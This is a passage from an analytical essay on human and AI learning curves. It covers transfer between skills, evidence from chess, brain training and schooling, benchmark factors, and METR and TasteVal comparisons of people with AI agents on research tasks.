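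Novikov's own mathematics allows for this. In one version of the model, all situations are equally common, but the chance of mastering a new one depends on how much the learner already knows. A constant chance gives an exponential. A chance that rises in proportion to what the learner knows gives an S-shaped curve of the same form as the delayed exponential. If the chance instead falls in proportion to the square of the share still to be mastered, the result is a power law with an exponent of 1/2, as in the Zipf environment with β at 1. The general model therefore doesn't imply that the environment matters more than the learner. To show that, Novikov needs evidence from outside the model that learners differ less than environments do.

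### Chess

Exponentials fit the ratings of chess players over their careers better than power laws do, even though chess seems to be an environment that should produce a power law. No player meets more than a tiny fraction of the possible positions, and Neumann and Gros cite earlier work that found the popularity of openings follows Zipf's law among both experts and amateurs.

The rating scale is an obvious candidate for a common cause, because it is logarithmic. In the Elo system, a player's expected score against an opponent is the player's share of the two players' combined strength, and a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. Neumann and Gros report that AlphaZero's strength grows as a power of the compute used in training, so its rating rises by a fixed number of points each time compute doubles. If a person's strength were proportional to the number of games played, their rating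 would rise by about 120 points with every doubling.

But if human strength grew as a power of practice, ratings on a logarithmic scale would grow as the logarithm of practice. Unlike an exponential, that curve never levels off. A power law with an adjustable asymptote approaches a logarithm as its exponent approaches zero, so it should fit the ratings better than an exponential. The logarithmic scale therefore makes the exception harder to explain.

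Other features of chess careers might explain it. Ratings compare players with one another, so a player whose opponents are also improving can get better without gaining points. Many players also practise less as they get older, which flattens a graph of rating against years.

The way people forget could also determine the shape of their practice curves, even in a heavy-tailed environment. Suppose that a player has a small chance, u, of forgetting any given position during each game. The player's knowledge of position k then approaches a steady level at the rate p_k + u. That rate can't be lower than u, however rare the position is, so the curve ends as an exponential. If u is 0.001, the slow improvement expected from positions met once in 10,000 games doesn't appear, because the player usually forgets them before they come up again. In Novikov's version, by contrast, a learner can forget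 a situation only when it comes up. This lowers the ceiling on performance but keeps the slow tail, so the curve remains a power law.

A direct comparison with AlphaZero would help, but existing results don't provide one. Neumann and Gros studied Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers, and their curves compare separately trained networks of different sizes, whereas a chess player's practice curve follows one person over time.

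### What counts as a situation?

Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out transfer, interference between skills, and generalisation. In the model, a learner either has or hasn't mastered a situation, and mastering one doesn't help with the others. A chess player who understands an ending would have to learn it from scratch if one irrelevant pawn moved. However much people and networks transfer, neither could do much without any generalisation. For example, most long passages that a language model processes are new to it as a whole.

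A defender of the theory can say that the situations are classes of similar cases, such as "endings with an extra rook". But the theory assumes that the environment determines how common each situation is, and the number and frequency of these classes would also depend on how the learner groups cases. A strong player may see one familiar type where a beginner sees hundreds of unrelated positions. Hutter raises the same problem for machine learning. The theory would still work if someone could divide the cases into classes in advance, but a good division probably depends on how much data the learner has seen.

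### Inferring a mechanism from a curve

Novikov also argues that the shape of a curve doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. Differences between learners, differences in the steepness of a network's loss and differences in how often situations occur can all produce a power law with the same exponent. This argument weakens decades of attempts by psychologists to deduce the structure of the mind from practice curves, including the inference from a power law to chunking. But it applies equally to Novikov's own thesis. If the shape doesn't reveal the mechanism, neither a power law nor an exponential is evidence about whether the environment is heavy-tailed.

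Experiments can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | In people | In neural networks | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare situations | Unfamiliar cases in varied work | Rare facts and skills in the training data | How often each situation appears |
| Mixed rates | Fast and slow learners averaged together | Steep and shallow directions of the loss | Which learners or directions the average includes |
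| Larger patterns | Chunking | Nested structure of text | Whether the parts recur in the same combinations |
| Racing memories | Instance theory | Repeated attempts at one problem | How often one item is repeated |

Changing the frequencies also matters in practice, because AI developers choose their training data. Neumann and Gros describe an experiment by Ruoss and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on positions from human chess games. The networks did better on chess puzzles when the positions were sampled evenly than when common positions appeared as often as they do in real games.

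Novikov calculates when this should help. Suppose four situations make up 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of what a learner will face later. With only two training examples, copying those shares prepares the learner for 57.5 percent of later cases on average, while equal shares prepare it for 43.8 percent. With 20 examples, equal shares do better, at 99.7 percent compared with 97.6 percent for copying. A learner should therefore concentrate on common situations when it has little training, and spend a larger share on rare ones when it has a lot. If rare situations slow a language model's improvement, the exponent that developers measure depends partly on the mixture of text they choose.

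## Does learning one thing help with another?

Most of the theories in the last section leave out transfer, which is improvement on one task caused by training on another. Transfer matters to forecasters because most of their measurements come from a few fields, such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. A steep curve in mathematics can indicate progress in other abilities, such as law, medicine or planning experiments, if training transfers to them, but it is weak evidence about them if a model has to learn each skill separately.

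Even slight transfer could matter. If training one of 100 skills raises it by one point and each of the others by 0.01 points, the other 99 gain 0.99 points in total, about as much as the trained skill.

### Identical elements

An old argument for teaching Latin and mathematics is that they strengthen the mind like a muscle, so that it works better on everything else. Taatgen traces this idea back to Plato in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested a much more modest version of it. They had people guess the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and told them the right answer after each guess. People became more accurate with practice, but when they judged other shapes, all but one of them improved less than they had on shapes like those they had practised.

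The improvement was uneven even within the trained range. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 but 3.1 for an area of 42. These figures rest on only ten guesses for each size, but Thorndike and Woodworth found more such jumps than chance would produce. They concluded that practice had led to many small, separate improvements, and that one skill helps another only where they share identical elements. The person who did as well on new shapes had learned to correct for a habitual error, and that correction works on any shape.

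The theory's weak point is how to identify the shared "elements". The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that the reasoning is circular if a researcher observes transfer first and then infers which elements the tasks must have shared.

In 1985 Mark Singley and John Anderson tried to avoid this by specifying the elements in advance. They described a skill as a set of rules, each giving an action to take under certain conditions. They wrote out the rules for three text editors, two that worked on one line at a time and one that showed a full screen. The more rules two editors shared, weighted by how often people used them, the more practice on one should help with the other. The prediction was good for the two line editors. For people who moved from a line editor to the screen editor, they predicted 33 percent transfer from the shared rules but measured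 62 percent.

Taatgen thinks that Singley and Anderson's rules were too large, and splits them into steps that each move or compare a single piece of information. Many of these steps don't depend on the subject matter, so two tasks can share them without looking alike. This explains transfer between the text editors better, and it allows for transfer between dissimilar tasks (far transfer) as well as similar ones (near transfer). But the smaller the steps are, the more any two tasks will have in common, so a theory of this kind also has to predict when transfer will be small.

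People also fail to use knowledge that would help them. In a 1980 study that Taatgen describes, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak told people about a general who captured a fortress by splitting an army into small groups, because a large force would have set off explosives. The same people then had to work out how a surgeon could destroy a tumour with radiation without burning the healthy tissue around it. Only a few saw that the surgeon could use several weak beams.

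### Seventy digits and six letters

One of the best-known examples of a skill that did not transfer comes from the college student whom Ericsson cited for improving at a memory task by over 1,000 percent. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) calls him S.F. He listened to random digits, one per second, and repeated them in order. At first he could repeat 7 digits, like most people. After 18 months and about 200 hours of practice he could repeat 70, and his curve showed no sign of levelling off.

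S.F. was a good long-distance runner, and he remembered the digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He also arranged the groups of digits in a hierarchy so that he could find them again. After he had practiced for three months, Chase and Ericsson tested him on letters instead, and his span fell to about six consonants. They concluded that his short-term memory had not grown, and that he had learned to store digits in long-term memory.

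That was a single session with one person, fairly early in his training. Still, letters are about as close to digits as a memory test can get. A forecaster who took S.F.'s curve to measure memory in general, rather than memory for digits, would have predicted a tenfold improvement in his memory for letters, which hadn't improved.

Chase and Ericsson did succeed in teaching the method to a second runner, who after about 75 hours was ahead of where S.F. had been at that stage.

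### Brain training

Since then, many psychologists have tried to train general abilities directly, mostly with exercises for working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined several meta-analyses, covering 21,968 people, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*. They measured, in standard deviations, how much more the trained group improved than the control group. One standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale.

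| Kind of transfer | All control groups | Active control groups | Active control groups, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near: from working-memory training to other memory tests | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Far: from any programme to reasoning, language and other skills | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

An active control group does some other demanding activity, so its members have a similar reason to expect to improve. Without one, a researcher can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of enthusiasm or attention. For example, children who took music lessons gained 0.19 on tests of other skills across all the studies, but 0.03 in the studies with active controls. The correction for publication bias allows for small studies that found no effect and were never published.

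Sala and colleagues' method pushed their final average towards zero. When a statistical test gave no clear sign of an effect, they generally chose whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero. But the average before this correction was only 0.04, or 0.6 points on an IQ scale, so the choice makes little practical difference. In *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, Aksayli, Sala and Gobet also found effects near zero on attention, intelligence, language and mathematics across 50 studies of Cogmed, a commercial working-memory programme.

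Sala and colleagues suspect that near transfer comes from people getting better at tests that resemble the exercises, rather than from better memory. If their working memory had grown, their reasoning should have improved too, because people with more working memory tend to reason better.

Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition", but their evidence comes from programmes that mostly lasted weeks or months and trained one kind of activity.

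### Schooling

School lasts much longer and covers far more, and it does raise general test scores. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies of 615,812 people. Children with higher scores tend to stay in school longer, so the paper included only studies that had some way of separating cause from effect.

| How the studies isolated the effect of schooling | IQ points per extra year |
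|---|---|
| Adjusting for a test taken before some people left school | 1.2 |
| Comparing people before and after a change in the law, such as a higher leaving age | 2.1 |
| Comparing children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

The 5.2-point gain needs the most caution because it comes from children aged about 10, and nobody has checked whether it lasts into adulthood. Many of the tests also covered subjects that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the rest. The other two methods give smaller gains, but these were still measurable in old age.

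Even the lower figures suggest that people learn more than particular tasks. The gains also extend to problems that don't depend on school knowledge. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (2022), a study of 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, more months of schooling were associated with better reasoning and working memory as well as more knowledge.

A person's total score can also rise because they improve on some of the tests, without any rise in general ability. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, compared these possibilities in 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11. At about 70 they took ten tests. People who did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single general factor, called *g*. If education raised *g*,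 it should have raised all ten scores in proportion to how strongly each depends on *g*. In the model that fitted best, education had no effect on *g* and was linked directly to seven of the ten tests.

The study was not an experiment, and in one check the best model fit only slightly better than one in which education raised both *g* and particular skills. But it shows how the two bodies of research could both be right. A school teaches dozens of subjects over many years, so even if each one helps only with similar tasks, a broad enough curriculum will raise the average on a broad test.

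### From English to Python

A language model's pre-training is closer to schooling than to brain training, because the text covers almost everything people write about. In 2021 Danny Hernandez, Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how much of that training carries over to a new kind of text. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, they trained some transformers only on code in the programming language Python. They trained others on ordinary text first and then on Python. They then asked how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to reach the same loss. This amount is the data that pre-training was worth:

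D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python data used after pre-training, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. The formula holds when Python data is scarce.

Making the model ten times as large multiplies the transferred data by 10^0.38, or about 2.4. Ten times as much Python multiplies it by only 1.5, so pre-training becomes less valuable relative to the available Python. If pre-training was worth 100 times the available Python, then after a tenfold increase in Python it would be worth about 15 times the new amount. With plenty of Python, pre-training could make small models slightly worse.

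Pre-training on a mixture of text and other programming languages helped with Python more than pre-training on text alone, as the theory of identical elements would predict. But text alone still helped a great deal, even though English prose and Python have little in common on the surface. The result is controlled, because the models differed only in whether they had the earlier training. However, it covers only loss on one new kind of text, and a lower loss on Python does not guarantee that a model will write working programs.

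### One number for many abilities

Forecasters more often rely on another kind of evidence, the correlation between benchmark scores. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić applied the psychologists' method to 1,232 models on a public leaderboard and found that a single factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation in their scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one component accounted for about 80 percent of the variation and three for about 97 percent. People are less uniform, as the figures that Ritchie and colleagues report for their ten tests imply that the largest factor accounted for about 43 percent.

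A general factor can appear without any transfer between skills, so finding one in models doesn't show that they have a stronger general ability than people do, or that training them on anything improves them at everything.

Imagine ten benchmarks that test ten unrelated skills. A model's score on each one is the logarithm of its training compute plus a random quirk that affects only that benchmark. Developers train the larger models on more of everything, so all ten skills improve together. If compute varies so much from model to model that its standard deviation is three times that of the quirks, the correlation between any two benchmarks is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. The share of the variation that one factor covers is then

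(1 + 9 × 0.9)/10 = 0.91

By design, training on any one of these ten skills has no effect on the other nine. Among models with the same compute, the correlation would disappear and the largest factor would explain about a tenth of the variation.

Real models differ enormously in compute. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, which share a design and differ mostly in size and training, the main component rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. People's brains don't differ in size by a factor of a thousand, which may be one reason the general factor in people is weaker. So the correlation between benchmarks is good evidence that abilities have grown together with the training methods developers have used so far, but we can't infer much from it about what would happen if a developer put all its effort into one field.

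The best-known single number for AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has one capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests, so it can produce one curve covering several years, even though older benchmarks became too easy to distinguish newer models. But it gives every model a single capability score, even if one number describes the model poorly. In 2025 Epoch AI also found a second pattern in the scores, which it named "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models tended to be better at acting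 as agents, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their overall level would suggest.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) in effect tests the index. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65 percent on these tasks, 17 points below Fable.

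Seventeen points is a large gap for two models that are supposed to be equally capable. The tasks all came from one organisation, whose graders may value things that another employer would not. The same two models might compare differently at a law firm, which also counts against using a single index. An index can still be useful for tracking progress over several years, when capability changes a great deal and the differences between developers are small by comparison. But two models released at about the same time are almost equal on the common factor, so most of the remaining differences between them are ones the index leaves out.

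### Training in one field and testing in another

Reinforcement learning gives a cleaner test of transfer, because researchers can train one model in a single field and measure it in others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training problems came from other fields. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model trained on those fields.

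Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training, which includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science. If they are right, reinforcement learning in one field helps in others partly by improving how the model uses what it learned in pre-training, so it should help less in fields that pre-training covered less. Good results in mathematics would then be a better guide to results in fields with a lot of public text than in fields with little.

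Whether learning transfers depends on the training method as well as the field. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at more than 20 models tuned for reasoning in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other fields. They then trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. The copy trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved its abilities elsewhere, while the copy trained to imitate written solutions often lost some of its general abilities. A correlation across released models can't reveal a loss like this, because developers rarely release a model that has got worse at most things.

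Psychologists would recognise a problem with these experiments, which is that a score can rise after training even if the model has learned no new skill. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model from the Qwen family at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. The random rewards can't have taught it any mathematics. Shao and colleagues think the training made the model use a style of reasoning it had already picked up in pre-training. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

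Training a model with random rewards serves roughly the same purpose as an active control group in a study of people. If training on mathematics raises a model's score in law, some of the gain may come from the mathematics and some from habits that almost any further training would have brought out, such as working through a problem step by step. Only the gain from the mathematics can be expected to grow as the model learns more of it. A change of habit raises scores once, across many fields at the same time, so a forecaster who treats that jump as a trend will predict too much improvement.

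## How do people and models compare on the same tasks?

Random rewards could raise a model's mathematics score because the model already had the skill, so existing skill can be mistaken for new learning. The same mistake is possible when a person and a model take the same test, because their results depend on both what each learned beforehand and how fast each learns during the test. Some comparisons count how much experience each needs to reach a given level. Others give both the same task and measure what they achieve with a given amount of time or money.

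### Driving and reading

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level. By this measure, people usually look far better than machines. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from August 2025, gives the example of driving. A teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours, more than 10,000 times as many, and were still learning to handle motorways and snow.

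The gap is about as large for language. The same post puts the training text of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens. A person who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about 1 billion words in 20 years. Meta trained LLaMA-3 8B, a small model by current standards, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. That is about 11,000 times what the person would hear.

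A language model learns far more facts from its training text than any person knows, and it learns dozens of languages. But a child also learns from seeing, touching and trying things, which a word count leaves out.

Differences in network size may explain part of the gap. Second Thoughts cites an estimate of 100 trillion connections in the human brain, compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion parameters in GPT-4, and larger networks learn more from each example. The re-fitted loss formula gives a rough limit to how much this could help. If the number of parameters were unlimited, the size term would vanish, and a model could reach Chinchilla's loss with about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. That is about a seventh of the data, but still more than a hundred times as many words as anyone could hear. The calculation extrapolates well beyond the models used to fit the formula, and it applies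 only to transformers trained by the methods of 2022. Still, it suggests that a bigger network of the same kind would not learn language from as few words as a child does.

### Does evolution count as training?

A common reply is that people aren't really beginners, because evolution has already trained them. Second Thoughts estimates that the human genome contains a few billion bits of information, and that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of decisions that natural selection has optimised. A language model's design probably reflects far fewer. This prior training would also explain why people find walking easy and long multiplication hard, while the reverse is true for machines.

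But the few billion bits in the human genome come to less than a gigabyte, too little to hold much knowledge. The parameters of LLaMA-3 8B take up about 128 billion bits at the usual precision. What people inherit must be closer to an architecture and a learning method, with some built-in preferences, than to a pre-trained network. The nearest equivalent in AI is the decades of research that produced the transformer, which isn't included in a model's token count. Evolution also can't have prepared people specifically for driving or Morse code, since both are too recent.

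Childhood is a better candidate for a teenager's earlier training. By 16, a person has spent about 90,000 waking hours learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. If those hours count towards learning to drive, the car has had tens of times as much experience as the teenager, rather than over 10,000 times as much.

### Who should be charged for pre-training?

The same question arises for a language model that learns a new task from a few hundred examples. It looks very efficient if we count only those examples, but including the trillions of tokens it was trained on earlier makes it look very inefficient.

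Both counts are legitimate. Counting everything makes sense for judging how good the learning method is. For predicting how soon models will be able to do a new job, it is better to count only the extra training the job requires, because the developer has already done the rest. The results on transfer from English to Python use the second kind of count, since they measure how much new data pre-training saves and leave out the data used in pre-training itself.

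A developer can also train one model and run a million copies, whereas a million accountants each had to learn language separately, from up to a billion words apiece. On the figures above, the model learns less efficiently than a person, but once it does the work of about 11,000 people, it has used less text per worker than they did, provided that all the copies need roughly the same skills.

### Learning within a prompt

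Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. After that, the model can learn only from its context window, the text it can take in at one time. Many researchers call this in-context learning. If a model can pick up an unfamiliar rule from two examples in a prompt, it is about as sample-efficient as a person, at least for that rule.

A Second Thoughts post suggests that examples in a prompt mostly help a model recall material from its training rather than teach it something new. It cites the fact that models in August 2025 still struggled with ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from a couple of examples. That evidence is now old, but the distinction between teaching and reminding still matters. If examples only remind a model of its training, it will do well with new combinations of familiar ideas and badly with ideas that were not in its training.

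A model also loses what it learns from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless it has saved notes that it can read next time. The post compares this to a new employee's first day, and says that models do all their work "in their first hour on the job". A programmer who finishes one part of a large project knows the code better and perhaps has a new way to test it, and these small lessons may eventually change the plan for the whole project. The lessons are lost if a separate agent (a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools) handles each part and its memory is then discarded.

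Reinforcement learning does change the parameters, but slowly. When the only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded, each attempt provides roughly one bit of information. That is tolerable when an attempt takes a minute, but if each attempt is a month-long project, a thousand copies of the model working in parallel would together do 83 years of work for roughly a thousand bits.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

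The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, used this weakness to argue against short timelines for human-like AI. AI companies were paying for practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in teaching them every program in advance, and if they won't, they are not about to replace human workers.

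Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether dots on a slide are macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told the biologist that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which change from day to day. Building a training programme for each task isn't worthwhile, so an employer wants someone who only needs to be told once how to do it.

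Defenders of short timelines can reply that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. This also limits the argument from copying, because a million copies can share general accounting skills but each would still have to learn its own client's books.

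Another reply is that the companies only need to automate AI research, and the automated researchers can then work out how AI systems can learn on the job. Patel found it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades.

The argument about the companies' behaviour is weaker than the one about the macrophages, which doesn't depend on what the companies believe. A company that expected models to learn on the job within three years might still pay for practice environments now, to earn money in the meantime and in case it was wrong.

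Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years and to arrive gradually, with diminishing returns. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a great deal from their work, but the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed. Patel guessed that this might produce another power law, in the number of copies. The theory of rare situations predicts the same thing if consultants' problems are heavy-tailed.

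By November 2026 Patel had changed the forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. That progress is limited evidence about work with macrophages, which, unlike a proof, can depend on how a laboratory prepares its slides. But it weakens the claim that a system has to learn like a child before it can make discoveries.

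### Small budgets and large ones

Comparing a person and an agent on a single task avoids having to decide how to count earlier experience. Researchers give both the same problem and measure how far each gets with a given amount of time or money.

In 2024, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench, an early comparison of people and AI agents on machine learning research problems. According to METR (2026), agents did better than people on small time budgets and worse on large ones. The agents improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while people started slowly and kept improving.

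In July 2026 METR proposed measuring agents by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which the two curves cross and a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. Its first example was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two experienced contestants implied in interviews that each 1 percent improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. METR then had six agents try to improve a version that trained in 85.56 seconds.

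After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated horizons of between zero and $3,000. A person would be expected to gain 1.2 percent, or about one second, for $3,000, so the best agents had gained that much when people caught up with them. METR regards the human figure as very uncertain, but the agents' curves flattened so quickly that a different estimate of human costs would not much change the improvement at the point where people catch up.

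Even when an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement. Once they have found those, spending more on agents adds very little, while people go on to find other kinds. If so, an agent will look worse relative to people on a program that other agents have already worked on, even if neither the agent nor the people have changed. It should do no worse, relative to people, on a program that people have spent years improving.

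The early pattern no longer holds for many tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually match or beat the skilled people whom METR tested on coding and optimisation. Another METR analysis, from July 2026, helps explain the change. METR (2026) sees some reason to believe that new models gain most at high budgets, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. If each new model only did the same work for less money, its whole curve of score against spending would shift to the left.

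Models compare less well with people on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

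People and models often work together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. METR assigned the models at random, so the difference is more likely to come from the models than from the people, although the experiment covered only one task.

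### TasteVal

Tests like these mix programming skill with skill at deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The person or model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The person or model then decides what to try next. This repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on one GPU or five days have passed.

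The eight tasks are drawn from the work of AI developers, such as choosing pre-training data or predicting people's preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote them from scratch so that no solutions existed online. They recruited 24 experts, many of whom had recently worked at leading AI companies or universities, and paid them to read up for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

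The main measure compares how much computing time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert's final score took 40 hours and the model reached it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results on individual tasks often differed by factors of ten or more. Fable 5.1 averaged about 1.7 times the experts' efficiency, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no more efficient than they are.

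The comparison favours the experts in some ways and the models in others. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the average of six attempts by each model against the best expert attempt on each task, which makes the human standard harder to beat. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a developer could have run the model about 30 times for the same money. But only processor time counted against the budget, so a model could think while the processor was idle without using up any of its budget, within the five days.

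If error is proportional to computing time to the power −0.1, being 2.3 times as efficient lowers the final error by only 8 percent. In TasteVal, too, efficiency has recently improved faster than results. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, measured from a weak starting solution, have doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear sign of acceleration.

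TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, which may be the most valuable part of a researcher's judgment. Every task also comes with a quick and reliable score, whereas researchers often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. To see how much the score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, and the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also always had the score, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people working without it.

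The tasks are also small. They run on one processor, one experiment at a time, while leading developers run many large experiments at once. And they seem to require little invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. Of these, 72 percent combined published techniques, 20 percent adjusted a known recipe, and 8 percent changed a technique in some important way. So TasteVal can't show whether people or models are better at finding new ideas.

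The records of the attempts show that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, a weakness that can't be seen in the scores. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

### Learning, searching and existing skill

A learner's best score can rise during a task through luck alone, so the rise doesn't by itself show learning. Suppose someone tries random solutions, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1, and keeps the best. After n tries, the average gap between the best score and 1 is 1/(n + 1), the same formula as for racing memories. The best score rises quickly at first and then more slowly, even though the hundredth try is no better on average than the first.

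Something like this happened in the NanoGPT runs. The best scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rose over time, but when METR retested their final programs, it found no improvement over the starting point. The agents had kept whichever runs happened to be fast. In TasteVal, older models such as o1 often found one working solution and then mostly tried different settings for it.

Newer models do seem to learn from their results. GPT-5 improved its score after 30 hours of computing time in only 21 percent of its attempts, compared with 43 percent for Fable 5.1. The tasks had no published solutions, so the models can't have just remembered the answers. This is some evidence that models can learn new things from information in the context window, as well as use it to recall what they already know, though they could have remembered most of the techniques they combined. Jaffe and Sherburn start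 every attempt afresh, so their results can't show whether doing one task would make a model better at the next, as it presumably would for an expert.

| Comparison | What it counts | What it leaves out | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to drive | Hours of driving | Years of seeing and moving | Learning |
| Words heard and tokens read | Language | Other senses, evolution, reuse of the model | Learning |
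| NanoGPT speedrun | Money spent on one program | All earlier training | Existing skill and search |
| METR's coding and optimisation tasks | Performance on a set task | All earlier training | Existing skill |
| TasteVal | Computing time for experiments | Earlier training, thinking time, choice of problem | Existing skill, with some learning |

A person's result also depends on how well they know the workplace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the people METR times have less context than professionals doing their own jobs. They spend part of their time learning unfamiliar code, as a new employee would, so a model that matches them has matched a skilled newcomer.

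Epoch AI held models to a higher standard, the work of its own employees, and no model met it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that on research tasks the models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The tasks and grading differ too much from METR's for an exact comparison. But models could well match a newcomer and still fall short of someone who has been in the job for a year, if the employee learned during that year and the model doesn't learn from one task to the next.

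## How well does the early part of a curve predict the rest?

An employer has to judge from a newcomer's first few months how good that person will be in several years. AI developers face a similar problem when they must decide from the results of small training runs whether to pay for a large one. Both need a formula that predicts results it wasn't fitted to. Predicting new results is harder than matching known ones, which a flexible formula can do partly by fitting noise.

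### Ten years of chess

Gaschler, Progscha and colleagues (2014), in *Playing off the curve*, fitted an exponential and a power law to each chess player's ratings in the first five years, then compared each formula's predictions with the player's later ratings. The 1,383 players had started between the ages of 6 and 20 and played in tournaments every year for at least ten years. Their ratings came from the German chess federation, which records almost every tournament in the country, including those in schools. The exponential fitted the first five years better for 88 percent of players but predicted the later years better for only 62 percent.

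| Age at first tournament | Players | Average gain, year 1 to year 10 | Exponential's error, first five years | Exponential's error, later years | Power law's error, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 | 173 | 894 | 83 | 198 | 381 |
| 10–13 | 689 | 641 | 60 | 150 | 225 |
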